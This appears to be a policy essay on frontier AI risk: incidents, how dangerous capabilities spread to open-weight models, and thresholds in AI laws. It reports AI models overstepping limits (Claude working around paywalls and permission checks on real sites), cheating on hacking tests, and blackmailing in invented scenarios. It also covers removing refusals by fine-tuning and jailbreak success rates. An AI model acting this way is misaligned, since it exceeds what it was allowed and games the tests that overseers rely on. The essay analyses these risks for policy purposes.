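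The models had been told to attack something because they were taking hacking tests, so the incidents aren't evidence that they would attack real companies while doing office work. But they show that a mistake can do more harm when the model is more capable. If someone had made the same mistake with a model that was bad at hacking, Hugging Face would probably have had no incident to report.

### Unintended actions on real websites

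In October, Anthropic disclosed more cases, some from everyday internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions to reach data that required payment or permission. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that these cases had done minimal harm and were much less serious than those of the summer.

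Anthropic didn't name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders can't easily check how much harm Claude did.

Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations. That should prevent many similar accidents, but it also makes the tests less like real use, so Anthropic may learn less from them about how Claude behaves in practice.

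Some of these cases came from internal use, so they are better evidence than the summer's incidents that a model may act in unintended ways during ordinary work.

### Staff doubts about unreleased models

Developers' own employees worry most about models the public can't use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. These people said many employees no longer believe the companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Some employees think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some fear that executives will put profits ahead of safety.

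OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models. It said it might slow down or hold back even when that was expensive, and that it had delayed a recent model's training to improve security.

The sources are anonymous, and it isn't clear how many of their colleagues agree with them. Worried employees may also be more willing to talk to a journalist. Still, these employees know more about the unreleased models than any outsider, and some would lose money if their company held a model back. Fortune (2026) reported that one researcher made similar points publicly in September, saying that employees were more worried the more senior they were, and that companies kept building because of commercial pressure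 and fear of less responsible rivals.

Keeping a model inside the company prevents misuse by the public, but not the dangers of internal use that Ball and Ramakrishnan described. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were using an unreleased model heavily for programming and generating data. Mills attributes some of the summer's incidents, including the one at Hugging Face, to unreleased models. Comparisons of public models, such as those in the AI Safety Index, give little information about the risks of internal use.

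Such models may also be getting harder to check. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for AISI, found in December that frontier models are becoming more difficult to oversee.

### Evidence that protection is improving

Other results are more encouraging. In Anthropic's tests of whether models behave as intended, Mythos 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8, slightly worse than Mythos Preview, and better than all earlier Claude models and other developers' models. It also had the best result so far on an outside benchmark, made by Gray Swan, that measures whether attackers can control a model through hidden instructions. Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless actions to finish a task.

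In earlier experiments, frontier models from several developers resorted to blackmail in invented scenarios. Anthropic reports that newer Claude models do this much less in the original tests. But researchers have since found other kinds of misbehaviour in new scenarios, so a good score on an old test may partly reflect that developers knew what to fix.

Behaving as well as Opus 4.8 isn't enough if the new model can do much more damage. Mythos 5 was ten times as likely to produce a working exploit in the Firefox test, so it would have to behave much better to offset that. Its refusals were no better, since without outside safeguards it gave a harmless response to 97.1% of harmful requests, compared with 97.5% for Opus 4.8. Most of the extra protection for Fable 5's users therefore came from the classifiers around the model, and not all of Anthropic's staff and internal tests use the model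 behind those classifiers.

Overall, Anthropic still judges the risk from misaligned models to be very low. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025), which METR reviewed, rated it "very low, but not fully negligible". In June 2026 Anthropic again called the risk very low, but higher than before Mythos Preview. Its risk report that August concluded that its most capable models wouldn't require a pause as long as the company followed the safeguards it described.

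If these judgements are right, protection has roughly kept pace so far. But a label such as "very low" can cover a wide range of risk. If it means anything below one chance in 1,000, the risk could rise tenfold, from one in 20,000 to one in 2,000, without changing the label. Anthropic is also assessing itself, and the August conclusion depends on safeguards working as planned.

### How looking for failures can make a company look worse

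Much of the evidence against the largest developers comes from the developers themselves. Anthropic searched its records and published what it found, including cases outsiders would probably never have connected to the company. In October it said it wanted to publish such reports more often. This openness counts in its favour, but it makes comparisons with other companies misleading.

The number of incidents a company reports depends on three things:

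reported incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share published

Here is another example with invented numbers.

| Company | Actual incidents | Share detected | Share of those published | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches carefully | 100 | 60% | 80% | 48 |
| Hardly searches | 300 | 5% | 20% | 3 |

Anyone who counted public reports would think the first company was 16 times as dangerous, even though it had a third as many incidents. If it improved its monitoring and detected 90% of its incidents, it would report 72 and seem to be getting worse.

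Developers differ in how closely they monitor their models for safety problems. In an undated article on an earlier AI Safety Index, Axios reported that xAI and Meta had risk frameworks but no commitments to safety monitoring. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't see most of what the model does on other people's computers. A lack of reported incidents from such companies is therefore weak evidence that their models are safe.

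The bias doesn't excuse every incident that a large company reports. Some incidents would have become public anyway because they affected another business, so disclosing them is weaker evidence of openness. Companies also choose how to describe their failures, and Anthropic itself judged that October's cases did minimal harm. The largest developers may have more incidents, too, because they use stronger models more heavily.

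Having AISI run the same test on every model avoids part of the problem, because no company can look better by searching less. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models AISI checked had cheated in hacking tests. AISI treats its counts as minimums, since its monitoring may have missed some cases. A comparison with smaller developers would require their models to take the same tests.

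An outside auditor could also estimate how many incidents a company misses. Suppose the auditor searches the company's records independently and finds 20 incidents, of which the company had already found 15. The company probably detects about three-quarters of its incidents, so if it has found 60 in all, the true number is about 80. The estimate would be too low if some incidents were hard for both to notice.

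## What happens when smaller developers catch up

Even if the largest developers protect their models well, other companies will eventually build models with the same abilities. The public's safety then depends on how those companies protect their models and on what everyone else has done to prepare.

### Why capabilities spread

Capabilities spread partly because training gets cheaper. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) attribute this to chips that perform more operations per dollar and better methods that need fewer operations to reach the same result. The chips used for machine learning doubled in operations per dollar about every two years, while the computing power needed to recognise images with a given accuracy halved about every nine months. Together, these would cut the cost about 13-fold in two years (2 × 2^(24/9)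 ≈ 12.7). Language models became cheaper to train at a similar pace. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price.

As costs fall, more developers can afford a given capability, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The same budget also buys a better model than before, which they call the performance effect. The largest developers therefore tend to reach new capabilities first, and they can stay ahead even as everyone else improves.

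Suppose that costs fall tenfold every two years, as they did for GPT-3, and that a new capability costs $1 billion to train today. After t years it will cost

$1 billion × 10^(−t/2)

| Years from now | Cost of the capability | Who might afford it | What $1 billion buys, at today's costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | The largest developers | $1 billion of training |
| 2 | $100 million | A well-funded start-up | $10 billion of training |
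| 4 | $10 million | A small company | $100 billion of training |
| 6 | $1 million | A university laboratory | $1 trillion of training |

If budgets stay constant, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget is always two years behind:

lag in years = 2 × log₁₀(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget)

The real lag is much shorter. Anthropic spent about 19 times as much on research computing in 2025 as Z.ai did in the year to June 2025. By this formula, Z.ai should be about two and a half years behind, but at hacking, its models are only months behind. Budgets alone could explain that only if costs fell 19-fold in about half a year. Research spending is only a rough guide to what a company can spend on training one model, and Z.ai may spend much more now. But the example also leaves out distillation, in which a follower learns from a leader's outputs, because Pilz and colleagues assume for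 simplicity that developers have access only to models they train themselves.

A leader also loses its advantage when extra ability stops being useful. By the early 2000s, programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy, so spending more on that task brought little improvement. Similarly, a cheap model could become good enough to help someone make a particular weapon, and the existence of a better model would not make it less dangerous.

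Some dangerous capabilities could also appear first outside the largest general-purpose models. AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10²⁰ operations to train, roughly a thousandth as many as GPT-3. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar biological tools could help people develop weapons.

### How far behind open-weight models are

AISI based its July 2026 estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag in hacking on two kinds of test. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a technically minded beginner could do to ones that normally require a specialist with ten years' experience. It also ran models ten times on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack on the network has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

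AISI then looked for the closed model that had performed about as well, and counted the months between the two releases.

| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
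| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI trusts the short tasks more because it has many of them and only a few simulated networks. It also made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimates them slightly. The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full-length run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's model.

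The lag in general ability seems similar. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Not every new open-weight model is this close in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Moonshot AI's model significantly below the newest closed models.

AISI cautioned that it couldn't predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would match the jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview had made in April. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came close within months. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report tests by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 could build complete, working attacks on software without human help, as Mythos Preview could. GLM-5.3 compares slightly less well on Epoch AI's index,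 where it lags by six to seven months, as Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

All these estimates count from the date a closed model became known to the public. Developers use their strongest models internally before that, so the estimates understate how far open-weight models are behind the best models in existence.

### Why safeguards protect less once weights are public

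A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of the protection that money can buy, because published copies, like stolen ones, run without the developer's filters, monitoring and account bans. The model is still trained to refuse harmful requests, but a few hundred steps of further training can remove those refusals at negligible cost. People who don't want to do this themselves can download a model that someone else has altered. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models with the safeguards deliberately removed.

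The developer also loses the chance to repair its mistakes. When Amazon's researchers got past Claude Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier and applied it to every user. If someone finds a similar flaw in GLM-5.3, Z.ai can publish a corrected version, but an attacker has good reason to keep using the old one.

Z.ai took some care with GLM-5.3. It warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A company with a small budget can therefore choose to be cautious. But Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

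Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and more determined attackers have got past Claude's safeguards in other tests. But the result is consistent with what AISI found when it tested DeepSeek's model. Even if GLM-5.3 had refused every harmful request, that protection would have lasted only until someone trained the refusals away.

### Filtering the training data

Developers might do better by keeping a model from learning dangerous things. They can remove dangerous material from the data before pre-training, so that someone who gets past the model's refusals can extract less of it.

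*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested language models with 6.9 billion weights, trained on data from which text about biological threats had been filtered out. Earlier safeguards had generally failed within a few dozen steps of training meant to undo them. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of such training, on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed.

The computing power for such an attack is cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that it would take about ten hours on one rented H200 chip and cost about $50. The attacker would also need suitable text and enough skill to train the model.

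Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at AISI, then tested filtering on protein language models. These models learn from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, much as ordinary language models learn from text. They help scientists in biotechnology, but they might also help someone design a more dangerous virus. Developers usually publish the models' weights.

The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion weights, some on the full data and others on data without viral proteins. In one test, they compared the models' predictions of how mutations would change a protein with laboratory measurements. Filtering the data reduced the largest model's average correlation with the measurements by 0.124 for viral proteins and hardly changed it for other proteins. Filtering hurt larger models more than smaller ones. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation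 for viral proteins rose by 0.196 with the full data but by only 0.071 with the filtered data.

Most of the loss was in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. Filtering made almost no difference to predictions about mutations in the family that includes influenza. A developer that removed all viral proteins might therefore get much less protection against some viruses than the average suggests.

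The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing proteins, and almost all the lost ability came back. Even for the largest model, this took at most 20 hours on an H100 chip and cost less than $80.

Undoing the filter costs more for larger models. The model with 3 billion weights cost three to six times as much to restore as one with 650 million. If the cost kept rising in proportion to size, a model 100 times larger would cost up to $8,000 to restore, which a criminal group could easily pay. This is a guess about models far larger than any tested, and Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models.

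The study has other limits. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, all with the same basic design, and measured predictions about proteins rather than the ability to cause harm. They also left out the cost of finding the missing data. Most protein data is public, so that cost is small here, but it could be large for information that is harder to get. The models generally needed data on a viral family to predict its proteins well, so keeping the most dangerous data out of public databases might keep filtering effective for longer.

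AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) calls data filtering "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable". Filtering would probably be harder to use against hacking, since a model that knows nothing about how software fails would also be a poor programmer.

Some researchers are trying a related method that confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of the network during training. The developer can then delete that part before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for trusted users.

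### Buying time for defences

A careful leading developer can't stop a capability from spreading, but it can give others time to prepare. This time is the adaptation buffer, which Pilz and colleagues call the "critical period". If the leader publishes the weights of its best model, the buffer disappears at once.

Project Glasswing is the clearest attempt so far to use the buffer. Participating organisations used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. GLM-5.3 arrived about five months after Mythos Preview.

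Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix. To repair 10,000 flaws in five months, software makers would have to fix about 2,000 a month. If they fixed 80% of the flaws and 80% of users installed each fix, attackers could still use 36% of the openings (1 − 0.8 × 0.8), counting each flaw on each user's system as one opening.

Defenders can also lose part of the buffer before they know a capability exists. If the lag is six months, but the leader takes two months to discover what its model can do and another month to tell the government, defenders have only three months left. This is one reason Pilz and colleagues want leading developers to test their models thoroughly and share what they find. Governments could then estimate how soon the capability will spread and pay developers to build defensive tools, which they may otherwise have little commercial reason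 to build.

Preparing for biological attacks requires different measures. Companies that make DNA to order could screen requests for dangerous sequences, and governments could control the sale of some laboratory equipment. Both measures would still help after the knowledge needed to make a pathogen became public. But even a very good model might not find a cure for a disease that someone made with a slightly worse model. For capabilities that favour attackers this strongly, Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to restrict development, because no buffer would be long enough.

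People disagree about how much the months before GLM-5.3 mattered. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert revisits his earlier argument that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's weights had become public in April. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and Lambert had seen little public evidence of a great change. But in October a wave of critical software flaws was announced, and the people who respond to attacks were reportedly struggling to keep up. He still largely stands by the argument but is nervous about it.

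The announcements may be partly good news, because defenders have to find flaws before they can fix them. An attack also requires more than finding a flaw. Lambert describes how Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to make a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox, but a criminal would still have had to get people to visit the site.

But a quiet month after GLM-5.3's release is weak evidence of what would have happened in April. Defenders had been using Mythos Preview for months by the time GLM-5.3 came out, so the month may have been quiet because the danger was exaggerated or because the head start worked.

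### Whether open-weight models are the weak point

Some people conclude that governments should worry most about open-weight developers and those with fewer resources. *The Open-Weight Problem* argues that open-weight models deserve at least as much attention in biosecurity as the closed models of Anthropic and OpenAI. Open-weight models have weaker safeguards, and researchers have done far less work on strengthening them. If smaller developers catch up, the largest developers' care would matter less each year, because an attacker needs only one capable model without working safeguards.

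This view could lead to a ban on publishing the most capable models' weights, or to milder rules. Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban and wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. It also wants the United States to stop chip smuggling and large-scale distillation, which would slow Chinese developers. The blogger Xe Iaso objects in *Anthropic posted cringe on main* (2026) that this amounts to a ban on open weights.

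Whether open-weight developers could pass a safety test depends on what it requires. A careful developer could pass if its model only had to refuse dangerous requests on the day of its release. If the model had to remain safe after someone had trained the refusals away, no model with dangerous abilities could pass, however much its developer spent. The stricter test is closer to what an attacker would do, but it would also exclude some of Anthropic's competitors, which is a reason to have someone other than Anthropic design it.

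Others think the greatest danger is still inside the largest companies. danielms, who works for a company that serves open-weight models, argues in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (2026) that the main threat is AI that improves itself until nobody can contain it. According to the post, current open-weight models aren't capable enough to start that process, and a small developer couldn't use them for it anyway because research and training need huge amounts of computing power. The post says the largest developers' internal models are far ahead in AI research, and danielms thinks the gap is probably widening. The post therefore calls for governments to stop frontier development, which it says doesn't require banning open weights.

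The argument is persuasive about loss of control, because the models behind the summer's incidents came from the largest developers, and a company with more chips can run many more copies of a dangerous model. The argument is much weaker about misuse. Someone who wants to break into a hospital's computers doesn't need a model that can improve itself, and may be able to do it with GLM-5.3.

The two dangers are also connected. If a leading developer builds a model it can't control and decides not to use it, falling costs will eventually let a less careful developer build a similar one. Rules for the largest developers could delay that, but Pilz and colleagues point out that the leader may also shorten its lead by slowing down for safety.

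### The case for safer open-weight models

Open-weight models have real advantages, so people will keep using them. A hospital can run one without sending patients' records to another company, and nobody can change or withdraw the model once the hospital depends on it. Outside researchers can also study how these models work internally.

Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that the United States should make developing safer alternatives a national priority, or it will leave the world's open-weight models to China. A well-funded developer could filter the training data, pay for thorough testing before release, and withhold any model too dangerous to release without outside safeguards. Smaller companies that built products on its models would benefit from some of that work.

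Publishing a safer open-weight model would help most with accidents and casual misuse. If a hospital chose a model that was harder to hijack, its patients would be safer even if less secure models were still available. A determined attacker would download one of the less secure models instead. The safer model would have to be good enough for people to choose it, but if it were much more capable than other open-weight models, publishing it would give defenders less time to prepare.

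## Which developers the laws should cover

A safer open-weight model helps only the people who choose it, and a careful developer's safeguards protect only its own models. Laws can also bind developers that wouldn't be careful by choice, but legislators first have to decide which developers to cover. Covering too few may leave a dangerous model unregulated, while covering too many makes inspectors and small companies spend their time on harmless models.

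### Where the laws draw the line

Most laws on frontier AI apply when a model's training compute passes a threshold, when the company passes a certain size, or only when both happen. The table is based on *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, and on the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Trigger | Main duties |
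|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in September 2024 | Model above 10²⁶ FLOP that cost at least $100 million in computing, or a fine-tuned one above 10²⁵ FLOP and $10 million | Safety plan, ability to shut the model down, reasonable care to avoid mass harm |
| SB 53 (California) | Law since September 2025 | Model above 10²⁶ FLOP, from a developer with at least $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers |
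| RAISE Act (New York) | Law since December 2025 | Same as SB 53 | Published safety framework, incident reports |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Law | Frontier models | Similar to SB 53, plus mandatory outside evaluation |
| AI Act (European Union) | Law since 2024 | Model above 10²⁵ FLOP, or one the European AI Office designates | Model evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| FRONTIER Act (US Congress) | Introduced in July 2026, not passed | Model above 10²⁶ FLOP, with more duties for bigger companies | Reports on new models and incidents; frameworks and audits for bigger companies |

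AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms that all three states have enacted their laws. The European Union also puts lighter duties, such as technical documentation, on general-purpose models trained with at least 10²³ FLOP.

SB 1047 was the strictest bill. It put duties on companies that rent out computing clusters as well as on developers, and it included a shutdown requirement that none of the later state bills CSIS compared kept.

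The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, sorts developers into tiers using their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, including those of their affiliates.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Duties it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | – | – | Publish a report with each new model, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
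| Large | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit, register with the government |
| Very large | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Let a licensed outside organisation judge whether its protections are adequate |

The FRONTIER Act may not advance far in its present form. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes American AI legislation as largely stalled, though Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and their leaders want a bill. The sponsors would have to reintroduce the act in the new Congress.

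A law that starts at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, as the European one does, covers many more models than one that starts at 10²⁶. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI's data listed about eighteen models above 10²⁵, of which three, from xAI and OpenAI, were above 10²⁶. Both counts are probably too low because developers now rarely publish the training compute of closed models. For the same reason, outsiders can't say with confidence which companies a 10²⁶ law covers.

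### The veto of SB 1047

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so.

According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, most of the bill's supporters had defended the compute threshold as a rough proxy. They wanted to cover the generation of models that would follow GPT-4 and its rivals, and no research showed that danger begins at 10²⁶ FLOP. If the threshold is only a proxy, a dangerous small model is a reason to add a rule for small models, but it doesn't justify exempting the largest ones. Newsom's objection is stronger if legislators would consider the problem solved after passing one law.

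OpenAI's o1-mini, released in the same month as Newsom's veto, gave him some support by showing how capable a small model could be. But it came from one of the richest developers in the world, so a rule for large companies would have covered it, while a rule for large models almost certainly wouldn't have.

Under an early version of SB 53, California's attorney general would have had to send the legislature a plan after finding that less well-resourced developers might create a substantial catastrophic risk. Extending the law to those developers would still have required a new vote, and legislators later removed the provision. The European AI Office can directly designate a dangerous model below 10²⁵ FLOP, which is faster but gives officials more discretion.

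### The trouble with counting operations

The entity-based rule that Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on research into advanced general-purpose AI in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They expect this rule to need fewer updates, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than the models, and legislators can follow a company's budget more easily than its training methods.

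Defenders of compute thresholds answer that regulators can use them to identify which model to watch before training starts. Research spending can also be planned in advance, but it isn't tied to a particular model.

Counting the operations used to train a model has become harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that pre-training once took about 99% of a model's training compute, while by 2025 observers thought post-training took 10% to 20%. They say a legislator would now have to decide whether to count the computing used to write artificial training data, and whether to count operations that are repeated because training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point. A legislator would also have to decide how to count operations for a future model that might keep learning while people use it, since its training would never end.

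Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training, 1.5 × 10²⁵ for post-training and 10²⁵ to generate training data. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁶ with data generation and 0.95 × 10²⁶ without it, so whether a law with a 10²⁶ threshold applies depends on whether data generation counts. The FRONTIER Act counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but its definition doesn't mention generated data or failed runs. States could also settle these points differently, so the same model could count as a frontier model in New York but not in Illinois.

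A spending threshold also has unclear cases. A company might split its research among subsidiaries to stay under the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat connected companies as one, and that with so few companies at the frontier, such a trick would be obvious. It is harder to decide how much to count of the salary of an engineer who works on both an AI model and an advertising system. The FRONTIER Act also counts spending on security and evaluation, so a developer that spends more on safety moves slightly closer to the threshold for heavier duties.

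The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after the veto, found generic developer-level thresholds undesirable. A generic threshold uses a feature that any company has, such as its number of employees. A supermarket chain has far more staff than most AI developers, and a few hundred people can build a frontier model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal uses spending on AI research, which is much more specific than headcount, so the finding applies less strongly to it.

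### Two difficult cases

Suppose a small developer has $100 million in annual revenue and spends $200 million a year on AI research. It has used 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model that is nearly as good at hacking as the best in the world. A much larger company, with $50 billion in annual revenue, spends $2 billion a year on general-purpose AI but has produced only weak models, the largest trained with 10²⁴ operations.

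| Trigger | Covers the small developer? | Covers the giant? |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP | No | No |
| Training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes | No |
| AI research spending above $1 billion a year | No | Yes |
| Company revenue above $500 million | No | Yes |
| Above 10²⁶ FLOP and $500 million in revenue | No | No |

The 10²⁵ threshold gives the best result here, but it would soon stop doing so, because better training methods would let developers train an equally dangerous model with less compute than that.

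A law may reasonably cover a large developer even if its current models are weak. A company that spends $2 billion a year may have training methods worth stealing, and its next model could be much stronger. If it has nothing dangerous, it can show this in a short report. For anyone worried about misuse, failing to cover a small developer with a dangerous model is a more serious error, because the developer's revenue makes no difference to an attacker.

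SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply only when both the model and the company are large, so they exempt more companies than the other options but also miss more models. The FRONTIER Act would be somewhat better if the small developer's next model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, because the company would have to publish a report on the model and tell the government about serious incidents. It still wouldn't need a safety framework or an audit, because its spending of $600 million over three years would be too low.

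The bill lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them. Raising them would relieve start-ups if ordinary models keep getting bigger, but officials couldn't adjust the thresholds themselves if dangerous abilities came to require less computing power, as hacking has. An official who discovered a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would have to ask Congress for a new law.

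For such cases, a law could add a second trigger that covers any developer whose model has clearly shown a highly dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this might be reasonable but advise caution, because experts still disagree about what counts as evidence. This trigger would also work only if somebody tested the model. Government testers such as AISI and CAISI already examine open-weight models from small developers, so they could supply some of the evidence without relying on the company.

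### Who can afford to comply

A large company can pay for compliance more easily than a small one. If a safety framework, an audit and the staff to manage them cost $10 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $10 billion and 20% for one earning $50 million. A law that put the same duties on both could push the small company out of business and leave its customers to the large one.

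Flat fines also weigh more heavily on smaller developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer can owe up to $1 million for each day a violation continues, or $365 million a year. That is about three and a half times what Z.ai earned in 2025, but less than 1% of revenue for a company that takes in $40 billion a year. Such a company might find it cheaper to pay the fine than to delay an important model, although the bill also lets the government ask a court to order compliance.

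Exemptions and tiers reduce the burden on small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan say a high enough spending threshold leaves start-ups free to experiment, removes one pressure towards market concentration, and keeps scarce government experts for the companies that need them. However, a developer near the threshold has a reason to stay below it. Having several tiers weakens that incentive, because crossing each threshold adds only some of the duties.

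### The charge of protecting incumbents

David Sacks, an investor who was then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation that safety rules protect the companies asking for them. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes his claim that Anthropic was pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", meaning that it was bending regulation to its own advantage. Two weeks earlier, Newsom had signed SB 53. According to The Decoder, Anthropic was the only major AI company that had publicly supported the bill.

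Sacks has since made a version of the argument that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a campaign group's site, quotes him as saying that Anthropic may have been acting out of ideology, but that the rules would still help big companies and create "moats" that newcomers couldn't cross.

In October 2026 Sacks criticised a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress and that Politico had published. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the draft treated models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier models. Sacks thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but said the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". In November he added that the leading models take about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the draft's threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks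 Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

A rough calculation supports his point about the number. An H100 running at a third of its top speed would need about 4.2 million hours to perform 10²⁵ operations. At $4 an hour, that costs about $17 million, which many start-ups can raise, and the price will fall. A law that used 10²⁵ FLOP as its only trigger would soon cover companies that are not giants.

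However, Anthropic's published proposals also include a condition based on a company's revenue or spending. In 2025 the company suggested that a transparency law might start at about $100 million in annual revenue, or $1 billion in yearly research or capital spending, and invited start-ups to say what the thresholds should be. Its June 2026 proposal uses the 10²⁵ threshold but applies only to companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The proposal also ties fines to a company's worldwide revenue, which would hurt Anthropic more than a start-up.

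If a law covers only developers that earn or spend about as much as a large company, cheaper training alone can't bring a start-up under it. Sacks's warning is mostly wrong if the October draft kept this condition. If the draft dropped it, he is right that Anthropic's text would burden small rivals far more than the company's earlier proposals would.

### The complaint from the other side

Safety advocates criticized the same draft as too easy on the largest developers. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the government could block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent, and involved more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade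 a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model.

Hashim (2026) adds in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would have to weigh how blocking a model would harm the developer and its users. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that the draft didn't require the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim does consider the draft's provisions on company security, escaped models and AI that automates AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's.

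Anthropic's draft would also have pre-empted (replaced) several state laws. The FRONTIER Act would do much the same to SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. But the draft gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules later.

The two complaints fit together. A law that covered start-ups and also made it hard to stop the largest developers would come close to what a company would want if it sought protection from both rivals and regulators. Anthropic also had an honest motive for wanting a judge involved, because the Commerce Department had shut down its best models in June without giving detailed reasons.

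Anthropic has retreated on some of this. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, called the pre-emption wording "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wrote the draft because congressional offices had asked to see its existing proposals in legal language. Amodei said in December that he hadn't read the text and that his team had gone further than it was supposed to, according to *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (EconoTimes, 2026).

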